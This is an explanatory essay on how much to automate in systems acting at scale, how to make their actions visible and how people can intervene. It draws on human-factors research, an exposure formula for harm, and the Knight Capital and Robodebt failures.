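# Designing systems that act on their own at scale: how much to automate, what to show and how people can step in

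## What changes when a system acts on its own at scale

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out work without a person deciding each step. In a talk recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, traced the idea back to the unmanned balloons carrying explosives that Austria sent against Venice in 1849. Current examples include software agents that pay refunds or write code, programs that trade shares, and fleets of driverless taxis. These systems can take thousands or millions of actions, most of which no one looks at beforehand. Their designers decide how much of the work the system does, what people can find out about it, and how people can step in. Much of the vocabulary for these choices comes from human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together. Researchers in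 that field faced the same questions earlier in cockpits, power plants and air traffic control.

### Automation and autonomy

The National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), a chapter in a study of air traffic control, defines automation as a device or system that performs all or part of a function that a human operator used to perform. The chapter accepts that, under this definition, a car's electric starter stops being automation and becomes just a machine once drivers have forgotten the hand crank. Ito's wider definition also includes work a person could conceivably do. It suits products acting at scale better, because much of what they do, such as checking every message a company receives, is work nobody ever hired a person to do. In this wider sense, automation is a machine doing work, or making part of a decision, that a person did or could do.

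Autonomy is the extent to which designers have built a system to operate without its user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that developers can choose this extent separately from the system's capability. One of its examples is an agent that has only a calculator as a tool but may run all day in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums without supervision. A far more capable agent would have less autonomy if it had to consult its user before every action.

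This approach makes sense because an agent that can delete files and send payments has many more ways to cause damage than one that can only calculate. The National Research Council chapter makes a similar point with household machines: most people would let an alarm clock run itself but would give a baby-sitting robot little or no freedom. Capability still matters in practice, as the essay on AI agents concedes, because an agent that gets stuck every few minutes will need its user's help, whatever its designers intended. But capability only limits how much autonomy is useful, and designers can choose any level below that limit. The essay can therefore describe five roles for the user of the same agent, from operator to observer.

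### Supervisory control

Supervisory control lies between doing a job by hand and leaving a machine entirely alone. A person sets goals for an automated process, watches it and steps in when necessary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, took the name from the supervision of staff, in which a manager gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions, then report back in summary. The supervisor of a machine follows a similar cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result to plan better. The supervisor makes small adjustments quickly while monitoring, but uses lessons to improve plans over much longer periods. The simplest case in the report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

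Unlike a lift operator, the supervisor of a complex system cannot see the whole situation at a glance. Sheridan and Hennessy treat this as a defining feature of the job. Too much happens at once for one person to be aware of it all, and even a supervisor who had all the facts might be unable to weigh them. Their ideal system would therefore supply only the information a particular decision needs, in an understandable form, and would also draw attention to failures and suggest possible responses. They also note that one supervisor and one computer may direct many lower-level controllers. This makes supervision economical, but it also creates the problems that come with scale.

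A supervisor's position depends heavily on what the system does when the supervisor does nothing. Under management by consent, often called having a human "in the loop", the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, with a human "on the loop", it goes ahead unless the person overrides it. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that respondents strongly preferred consent, most often giving control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. More than three quarters said that automation had surprised them at some point.

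Consent gives pilots less control than their preference for it might suggest. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out wrongly. The pilots could refuse, but they often failed to notice these conflicts and let the action through, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss an error in how the automation carried out an instruction when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

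A person who only monitors a system also has trouble timing an intervention. An interruption is hard to justify before anything has visibly gone wrong, and by the time the fault is plain, there may be too little time left to correct it.

### Three settings, and an email filter

A designer has three settings to choose. The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does, and how far it goes beyond gathering information into deciding and acting. Visibility is what operators, affected people and auditors can find out about the system's actions, and how soon. Intervention is any act by which a person changes what the system does, from approving a single step to shutting it down. The National Research Council chapter reports a similar division by the researchers Sarter and Woods, who separated the autonomy, observability and authority of cockpit automation. Authority here means the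 power to do things that the pilot cannot override. The chapter's aircraft examples show that two machines that automate the same function can allow different means of intervention. The Airbus 320 had a protection system that kept the plane within safe limits of flight, and pilots could override it only by switching off certain flight computers. The equivalent systems on the MD-11 and Boeing 777 had soft limits, which the crew could exceed.

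Automation, visibility and intervention are separate settings, but changing one alters what the other two must do. For example, a junk email filter in its mildest form labels suspect messages and leaves them in the inbox. The recipient still sees every message, so the label provides enough visibility, and they can intervene by ignoring it. If the filter moves suspect messages to a junk folder instead, a job offer can sit there unread for a week. The recipient then needs to be able to open the folder and return messages to the inbox, and would probably like a daily summary of what is in it. If the filter deletes suspect messages outright, the recipient loses both the folder and the restore button. The designer then has to replace them, for example with a notice telling the sender that delivery failed and a copy that the system keeps for thirty days.

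These choices also depend on each other in other ways. If the designer keeps the junk folder but puts it three menus deep, the restore button still works, but hardly anyone presses it because hardly anyone knows there is something to restore. The sensible response is to automate less, so that the filter moves only messages that are almost certainly junk and labels the rest. If the designer saves storage by not keeping copies of deleted messages, a summary sent after deletion can only list what was lost, so users have to be notified before the deletion.

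In a hypothetical example, a person receives 60 genuine messages a day and a spam filter wrongly flags one in 200 of them. That is about two a week, which the person can find by checking the junk folder every Friday. At a company with 10,000 such mailboxes, the same error rate means losing 3,000 genuine messages a day. If the filter deletes mail at the server, before it reaches employees, only an administrator could catch the errors, and would have to pick those 3,000 messages out of several hundred thousand pieces of real junk.

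### What scale adds

In *Towards an Ethics for Roboticists*, published by Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, then a doctoral student in robotics, called reasoning about scale the crux of any ethics for autonomous machines. Lambert observes that computer scientists are good at abstraction, which makes it easy for them to treat anything outside their own component as someone else's problem. Yet some effects appear only when there are many machines. A single driverless car is a curiosity to pedestrians, but once such cars make up, say, a tenth of the traffic, their combined behavior may determine when pedestrians can cross the road, even though nobody designing any one car decided that. The essay gives no data for this argument, but scale does change a supervisor's position in at least four ways: there is more activity than people can read, copies of one program fail together, events happen faster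 than humans can react, and separate systems affect one another.

The best evidence is on volume and comes from software, where a programmer's change usually needs a colleague's review before it joins the product. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November 2026 version of a paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who studied records from 655 firms. After firms adopted AI coding agents, lines of code rose by 44% and proposed changes by 35.7%, while the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Completed tasks rose by only 13.7%, an effect the economists describe as borderline. *AI boosts worker productivity* (Eastwood) reports a similar gap between activity and output, from a study of more than 100,000 developers by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. Coding activity rose by 140% with tools that work alongside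 the programmer, and by 180% when agents that work unattended were added. Releases of finished software rose by 30%, an estimate that excludes the unattended agents.

Woodruff had expected reviewers to start approving changes without reading them, but withdrew that claim after seeing the figures. Comments per change rose, bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and the firms moved labour from writing code to reviewing it. So people can absorb a rise in volume of a third or a half, though with delays. Woodruff points out, however, that the data don't record outages and that firms paying for this kind of analytics may be more disciplined than most. Firms also can't simply hire more reviewers, because people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. And a rise of half is small compared with the volume some products handle. Reading a million actions a day, at thirty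 seconds each, would take more than a thousand people working eight hours a day.

One response is to have machines review the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, and people may still take part in reviews at these organisations. An earlier version of the Chen and Stratton paper, covered in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), reports that AI agents wrote 23.3% of review comments and people wrote the rest.

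Machine review is vulnerable to correlated faults, in which one cause makes many actions, or many copies of a system, go wrong together. If 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging a certain kind of refund request, about ten will get it wrong, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. With 1,000 identical copies of a program that has the same 1% chance, the expected number of errors is still ten, but 99 times in 100 no copy errs, and once in 100 all of them do. Real copies fall somewhere in between, since they meet different inputs and many AI models vary their answers at random. Even so, a designer can learn little about the worst day from an average error rate. For the same reason, an agent reviewing the work of an identical copy of itself may miss exactly the mistakes that copy is prone to make. The survey in Kerner did not measure whether this happens.

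At the National Academy of Engineering forum, Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, noted that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a machine read it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. When a human driver misreads a defaced sign, the error is limited to that driver, but every car running the same vision software could misread it in the same way.

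Lin also said that trading programs working against each other can crash a market for milliseconds at a time, and that this happens more often than people would think, but gave no count. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react even to a simple signal, and far longer to work out what has gone wrong. A program that places 1,000 orders a second places 250 in that quarter of a second. At that pace nobody can consent to individual actions, and anyone monitoring the system learns about them only after they have happened. People can still control such a system by setting limits in advance.

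Interacting systems can also go wrong slowly, even when neither is faulty on its own. Lin's other case was a pair of pricing programs on Amazon that drove a textbook's price into the millions of dollars. This could happen if one seller's program always charged 1% less than its rival's, and the rival's always charged 25% more than the first. Each round would multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book would pass a million dollars after 47 rounds. Testing either program against a fixed competitor's price would not reveal the problem.

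Lambert's Interconnects essay illustrates how fast the opportunities for such trouble multiply. If every agent interacts with every other, 5 agents have 20 pairwise interactions and 100 have almost 10,000. These figures count the effect of A on B separately from the effect of B on A, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs for *n* agents. Counting each pair once halves them. Lambert calls this growth exponential, but it is quadratic, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the pairs. The number of possible groups of two or more does grow exponentially, from 26 with 5 agents to about 10³⁰ with 100. A developer might test every pair among 100 agents but could never test every group. These counts are upper limits, because most real systems interact with only a few others.

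Lambert doubts that any fixed set of principles could cover interactions this complex, and expects guidelines to grow case by case, as they did at the US Food and Drug Administration. Lambert sums up the agency's history as people making mistakes and the authorities then changing the rules to prevent a repeat. Lambert thinks some of this is unavoidable in a free market, since guarding against every concern beforehand would stifle innovation, but wants practitioners to make better decisions earlier.

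The two halves of the essay are in tension. People can learn from early mistakes when those mistakes are small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice. A correlated fault in a product with a million users may be neither small nor obvious, and the first case can be the disaster that the rule should have prevented. Most rules will probably still come from case-by-case learning, but that makes designers responsible for keeping the first failure small.

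A good place to start is therefore to estimate how much harm a fault could do before someone notices and stops it. With that estimate, a designer can choose how much to automate each function, decide what people will see and which actions need approval, build ways to override, stop and undo actions, and test the controls together. The designer can then compare the finished checklist with published guidelines, legal duties and the older robot rules.

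## Estimating how much harm a fault can do before it is stopped

The estimate starts with an inventory of every action the system can take. For each action the designer records how often the system takes it, what it costs when it is wrong, who bears that cost, whether anyone can undo it, and whether errors would be scattered or correlated. For a hypothetical phone company's billing program, the inventory might look like this:

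| Action | Rate | Cost when wrong | Who bears it | Can anyone undo it? | Likely pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a payment reminder | 200 a minute | A few cents of annoyance | Customer | No, but it hardly matters | Correlated, if the template is wrong |
| Add a late fee | 50 a minute | About $25 in staff and customer time | Customer and company | Mostly, with a credit | Correlated, if payment data arrives late |
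| Disconnect a line | 1 a minute | Anything from a missed chat to a missed ambulance | Customer and others | The line, but not the missed calls | Correlated, for the same reason |
| Report a debt to a credit agency | 1 a minute | Possibly a refused loan | Customer | The record, but not what lenders have already seen | Scattered, if clerks mistype payments |

The inventory should cover everything the system can do, which for an AI agent may be far more than its designers have in mind. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) mention in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that the payments company Stripe connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. The paper describes each deployment separately, because an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. A new model, tool or credential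 can also raise the risk without anyone deciding to accept more, so someone has to revise the inventory after each such change.

Correlated faults are easy to miss when each system has its own inventory. Hsu and colleagues point out that if many agents come from one platform, an over-broad credential template puts the same fault in all of them, which would not appear in any single agent's description. Shared templates, data feeds and models therefore need their own inventory entries.

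### What counts as undoing an action

An "undo" button is weak evidence that an action can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the person or program responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A fee on a phone bill can fail the last condition even if the company credits it back, because a customer who saw the fee may already have skipped another payment to cover it.

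Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4. R1 requires exact restoration, while R2 allows a limited difference that the responsible party accepts. R4 includes any action the classifier does not recognise and any content deliberately sent to outsiders, even if the sender can delete it later.

In their experiments on files and databases, undoing a change could destroy later work. Restoring a saved copy of a file wiped out edits made since, and deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row added afterwards. This is a problem for *Revisable by Design* (2026), which treats a task's reversibility as fixed by its tools and known before the work begins. The tools determine whether an undo exists, but its effect also depends on what has happened since the change, so a change that is reversible at first may not stay reversible.

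Classifying actions also takes judgement. Sufi checked 148 of the paper's draft ratings of agent tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Of these, 75 matched the draft and 67 were rated less reversible. One AI-assisted reviewer, who is also an author, can't settle which ratings were right, but designers should probably expect their first guesses to overstate how reversible actions are.

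The harm an action could do needs estimating even if the action can be reversed. Reconnecting a phone line is easy, but an hour without it can be disastrous. Rare irreversible actions also add up. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible. If that rate held for a product taking a million actions a day, 8,000 of them would be irreversible.

### The exposure formula

With the inventory, the designer can estimate exposure, the harm a fault can do before someone notices and stops it:

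**exposure = actions per minute × share wrong × cost per wrong action × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)**

Multiplying the number of actions per minute by the share that are wrong gives the number of wrong actions per minute. Multiplying that by the harm each wrong action does gives the harm per minute, and multiplying again by the number of minutes the fault runs gives the total harm. The calculation assumes that the rate, the share and the harm per wrong action stay constant while the fault runs.

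Reliability engineers at Google Cloud rank risks to online services by similar quantities: time to detect, time to repair, impact on users and time between failures. The exposure formula omits time between failures because it gives the harm from a single fault. Multiplying the result by the number of such faults expected in a year gives the expected harm per year.

Suppose payment data arrives late and causes the billing program to charge 4% of its late fees wrongly. If the program charges 50 late fees a minute and each mistake costs $25, the harm is $50 a minute. If staff notice after six hours and need another 15 minutes to stop the program, the total harm is $50 × 375, or $18,750. Halving the share of wrong fees would halve that total. An alert that cut the time to notice from six hours to 15 minutes would reduce it to $1,500. To get the same result through accuracy alone, the company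 would have to cut the share of wrong fees from 4% to 0.32%.

In the formula, a tenfold cut in the time a fault runs reduces harm as much as a tenfold cut in errors. The cut in time is often easier to achieve, especially where nobody has been monitoring the program. The formula uses the share wrong during the fault, which may have little to do with the program's usual error rate. A program that normally makes one mistake in a thousand can get everything wrong after a bad update. A good alarm also limits the damage from errors that designers didn't foresee, which testing is unlikely to reduce. Faster detection can only reduce the harm so far, because if stopping the program takes 15 minutes, even instant detection would leave an exposure of $750.

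A lower error rate helps even less when a company relies on complaints to find faults. Suppose the phone company investigates after ten complaints, and one wronged customer in 50 complains. It will charge about 500 wrong fees before it investigates, whatever the error rate. This takes 250 minutes at a 4% error rate and 500 minutes at 2%, but the harm is about $12,500 in both cases. In general, if *k* complaints trigger an investigation and a wronged person complains with probability *q*, the expected harm before detection is the harm per wrong action times *k*/*q*. This doesn't depend on how often the system acts or what share of its actions are wrong. A lower error rate still reduces the harm per day, but the fault runs for longer before anyone notices it.

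The value of *q* can be very low. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, which covers insurance bought through the US government's marketplaces, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials that were appealed and reversed the rest. Patients may be more likely to appeal a wrongful denial than a correct one, so *q* for wrongful denials could be above 1%. Even so, an insurer that inferred its error rate from the number of appeals would have very little evidence.

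People who never complain distort the estimate in another way. If a company estimates the cost of mistakes only from the cases it sees, it will miss the customer who went without something else to pay a wrong fee. The formula also adds up everyone's losses as if they were interchangeable, but $25 matters more to some customers than to the company, so the inventory records who bears the cost.

Some wrong actions keep doing harm until someone corrects them. If each does harm at a steady rate, the earliest ones do the most damage. If the company corrects them all when it stops the fault, total harm is proportional to the square of the time the fault ran, so doubling the time quadruples the harm. This formula fits irreversible harm worst. An average harm figure for wrongly disconnecting a line would combine thousands of minor nuisances with perhaps one death, and would describe neither accurately.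 Designers need to consider actions that can cause irreversible harm separately, however little they add to the total.

### A fast failure: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million through a software fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought against the firm by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the main findings.

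Knight's order router, SMARS, took customers' orders, known as parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges to fill them. The router still contained Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a parent order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight intended to delete Power Peg, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

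On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

Knight had a warning before this happened. From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30, so anyone who had understood the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before it cost Knight any money.

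At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account whose holdings included trades Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could block orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limits or send automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting shares bought and shares sold short. At the average rate these positions grew, they would have passed $2 million in about a second, so an automatic limit could have stopped the fault almost immediately.

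Knight also had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad release, but Knight's previous version contained Power Peg, so those servers began to malfunction as well.

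By the end, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades, nearly all of them wrong. That is about 89,000 trades a minute at an average loss of $115 each, or about $10.2 million a minute. Senior staff saw the problem at the opening, so most of the 45 minutes was spent stopping the fault rather than noticing it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

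Knight had a smaller failure the previous October, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC found that the firm did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. A list of every system that could send orders would have included SMARS.

### A slow failure: Robodebt

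Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme often had only a yearly total from tax office records, which it spread evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging would show an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. Such cases were bound to be common, because about 53% of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to another, according to official figures from 2014 cited in an Austaxpolicy article.

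For years, the government had matched tax and welfare records and had people check the results. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, which reproduces the overview of the official inquiry's report, describes how this worked. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files most likely to involve an overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more specific pay information. Robodebt dropped these checks. Recipients now had to go online and disprove the tax figure, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. If they didn't, the system averaged the figure and could raise a debt. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters.

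In September 2016 the Department of Human Services went from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. Its officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department had not properly evaluated its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of people made contact. It could therefore have expected most people not to respond, and the system used averaging when they didn't. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

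The share of these debts that were wrong depends on the standard used. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) mentioned a reported error rate of 20%, or around 4,000 notices a week. But the government later conceded that it had no proper legal basis for any debt that rested on averaging alone (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). By that standard, every such debt was wrong, even if the person did owe something, and a designer who had entered 20% in the exposure formula would have missed most of the wrong debts.

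The public noticed quickly, and in December 2016 and January 2017 newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. Formal complaints were a much weaker signal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, received 331 complaints about debts from the online system between November 2016 and March 2017. That is roughly one for every 300 people who had an averaged debt by late January, though others will have complained elsewhere.

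The scheme still continued for almost three more years. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. When criticism mounted in early 2017, ministers defended the scheme. That April, the acting Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), criticised technical problems but accepted that the debts the system raised were accurate on the information available. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018, outside solicitors sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department did not have the opinion finalised or act on it.

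Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and went on averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Case-by-case appeals work reasonably well for scattered errors. With a correlated fault, they can resolve the cases of the people who object most effectively while leaving the cause in place. When a recipient took the department to the Federal Court in 2019, it again corrected the individual case, recalculating the debt to zero in the hope of ending the lawsuit. It stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only that November, after the Solicitor-General had advised against it and when a second court case was about to settle.

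By then, according to the Federal Court of Australia, the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later repaid the money and cancelled the debts. It also agreed to two settlements, one of about A$112 million, approved in 2021, and another of up to A$548.5 million, which the court approved in June 2026. The court noted many documented deaths connected with Robodebts. The new settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death, a harm that an estimate based on the size of the debts would have missed.

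### Speed and duration

The two failures differ enormously in speed and duration. The Robodebt column uses averages over the whole life of the scheme.

| | Knight Capital | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | About 89,000 trades a minute | About one person every five minutes |
| Average cost of each | US$115 lost | A$4,070 demanded |
| Harm per minute | US$10.2 million | A$770 |
| Time to notice | Minutes at most, once trading began | About 18 months, or four after the full launch |
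| Time to stop | Most of 45 minutes | About 34 months |
| Total | US$460 million | A$1.763 billion |

At Knight, the rate of the router's actions contributed most to the harm. At the average pace of losses, the firm would have lost about $50 million even if staff had stopped the router within five minutes. A faster response from staff could have reduced the damage, but only an automatic limit could have kept it small.

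In Robodebt, the time taken to stop the scheme accounted for most of the harm. As many as 330,000 of the 433,000 people who received unlawful debts got them after January 2017, when the problem was already public knowledge. The scheme moved slowly enough that even a monthly review would have been sufficient, provided the reviewers had the power to halt it.

Officials and ministers were responsible for Robodebt's unlawful rule, and the software largely did what officials had asked of it. Robodebt can still be treated as a fault because automation determined how far the rule could spread. At 20,000 reviews a year, the old process would have taken more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people, and the officers carrying it out would have had many chances to find out what someone had actually earned.

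Robodebt also shows that the time to stop a system includes the time it takes someone with authority to accept that there is a fault, which testing a switch doesn't measure. That person may be the one who promised the savings. The Australian government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. Designers' estimates should therefore include the time it would take to convince whoever has most to lose from stopping the system.

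## Choosing the degree of automation for each function

Once designers have estimated the exposure for each action, they can decide how much of the work behind it to automate. The phone company's billing program could reasonably send payment reminders by itself, but not disconnect lines. Researchers have spent almost fifty years describing the options between manual and fully automatic operation. Their descriptions have held up better than their predictions of how each option affects the people in charge.

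### Ten levels and two thresholds

The best-known description of degrees of automation comes from a 1978 MIT report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on how people and computers could share control of undersea robots. It lists ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The table gives them in their usual modern wording, with product examples from Mutlu's *AI as Design Material*, a university lecture on interaction design.

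| Level | What the computer does | Mutlu's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts | Notepad |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Google Search (levels 2 to 3) |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Spotify's Discover Weekly playlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Google Maps |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Gmail's Smart Reply |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Autocorrect |
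| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Gmail's spam filter |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Background app updates |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Nest thermostat |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Anti-lock brakes |

Mutlu marks an important threshold between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person acts, which is called management by consent. From level 6, the machine acts unless a person stops it, which is called management by exception. If the only person reviewing a refund agent's work falls ill, a level 5 agent will issue no refunds, while a level 6 agent will issue every refund it has decided to make.

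The other threshold lies between levels 7 and 8, where the machine stops reporting everything it does. Reports only help if someone reads them, so a system designed for level 7 effectively operates at level 8 if it sends 10,000 notices a day to an inbox nobody opens. Knight had a similar problem when its staff didn't read the 97 emails.

Even simple products can be hard to assign to a level. Mutlu puts autocorrect at level 6, but it changes the word first and lets the writer undo the change afterwards, which is closer to level 7. The difference between a veto beforehand and an undo afterwards hardly matters for a misspelt word, but for a bank transfer it could mean losing the whole sum.

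### Four stages, each with its own level

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level for each. In Mutlu's example, Google Maps gathers traffic data and calculates routes at level 8 or 9, suggests a route at level 4, and leaves the driving to the driver.

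The degree of automation combines stages and levels, so it rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on a later one. Designers can use this to rank many systems, but not all. For example, one medical program might make the diagnosis and leave the treatment to a doctor, while another takes the doctor's diagnosis and chooses the treatment. No existing scale can show which is more automated overall.

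Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a procedure for choosing levels. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and asks how it would affect the mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills of the people who work with the system. Situation awareness is a supervisor's grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing and will do next. Complacency means checking too little because the system is usually right. The designer adjusts any level that does badly, then considers how reliable the automation is, how much harm its wrong decisions and actions would do, and how easily it would fit in with other systems. Changes at this point can alter people's work again, so the designer then rechecks the effects on people and repeats the process.

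A hypothetical system manages insulin for 30 hospital patients with diabetes. A sensor on each patient measures blood sugar every five minutes, for a total of 8,640 readings a day. No nurse could keep up with that, so the system gathers the readings and forecasts each patient's blood sugar with little human involvement. The designer first proposes that the system also choose and deliver every dose, and inform a nurse afterwards.

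This would save a lot of work but do badly on the other three effects. Nurses would no longer know why a patient was getting more insulin, would have little reason to check doses that are nearly always right, and would gradually forget how to calculate them. The designer therefore has the system suggest each dose and wait for a nurse's approval. Nurses can't approve a change every five minutes, so the system makes its suggestions at six set times a day. At a minute each, the ward's 180 approvals take three hours of nursing time. Some nurses may still approve doses without much thought, as Olson and Sarter's pilots accepted instructions that contained conflicts.

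When the designer considers reliability and the consequences of errors, giving insulin and withholding it look very different. If a sensor reads too high, the system may suggest an overdose, which can kill. A reading that is too low may make the system pause the pump needlessly, but half an hour without insulin rarely does lasting harm. A patient whose blood sugar really is falling may not be able to wait for a nurse. The designer therefore lets the system pause a pump by itself for up to 30 minutes.

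| Stage | Giving insulin | Pausing insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High | High |
| Analysing it | High | High |
| Choosing an action | Level 4: suggests a dose | Level 7: decides, then informs the nurse |
| Carrying it out | Level 5: delivers it after approval | Level 7: pauses the pump, then informs the nurse |

The designer now has to reconsider workload, because a batch of faulty sensors could pause all 30 pumps together and leave the nurses to check every patient within half an hour. The system could call in staff from another ward whenever more than a few pumps pause at once. A single level of automation for the whole system would have left the ward with either unsupervised doses or slow pauses.

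For more frequent decisions where mistakes cost less, a short calculation can largely settle whether to require human approval. Suppose that letting a refund agent pay without approval saves $0.50 of staff time per refund, and that each wrong refund a reviewer would have stopped costs the company $40. Dropping the approval saves money as long as reviewers would have stopped fewer than 1.25% of refunds (0.50 ÷ 40) as wrong. If reviewers catch only half of the wrong refunds, dropping it saves money as long as the agent's error rate is below 2.5%. Poor reviewing therefore strengthens the financial case for removing reviewers, even though improving the reviewing may be better. Like the exposure formula, this calculation is a poor guide to rare irreversible harm.

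### Five roles for the user

The ten levels describe what the machine does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, starts from what remains for the user to do and describes five versions of one agent. All five have the same model and the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and all are asked to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

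When the user is the operator, they plan and carry out the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code. It does nothing that the user hasn't asked for or approved, so the user keeps full control of the work.

A user acting as a collaborator shares control of the plan with the agent. The agent drafts the plan, and the user edits it directly and divides up the tasks, perhaps giving the agent the reading and keeping the data analysis. They work in parallel on a shared document. The user can take over any of the agent's tasks, for instance if the agent starts inventing references. But the agent may be busy with its own work when the user wants help.

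When the user acts as a consultant, the agent leads, and the user may no longer be able to edit its work or take it over. The agent asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further and whether its sources look reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent or ask it to redo a step. But to drop the data analysis from the plan, the user has to ask the agent and wait for a new plan.

An approver also loses any say in the plan. The agent displays its plan without inviting comments and chooses its own datasets. It contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a password or consent for a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. When writing the report, an agent might ask a consultant what it should look like, whereas it proposes a bulleted summary to an approver and asks for a yes or no.

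An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. If the agent misunderstands the question in the first minute, the user can only shut it down or let it finish.

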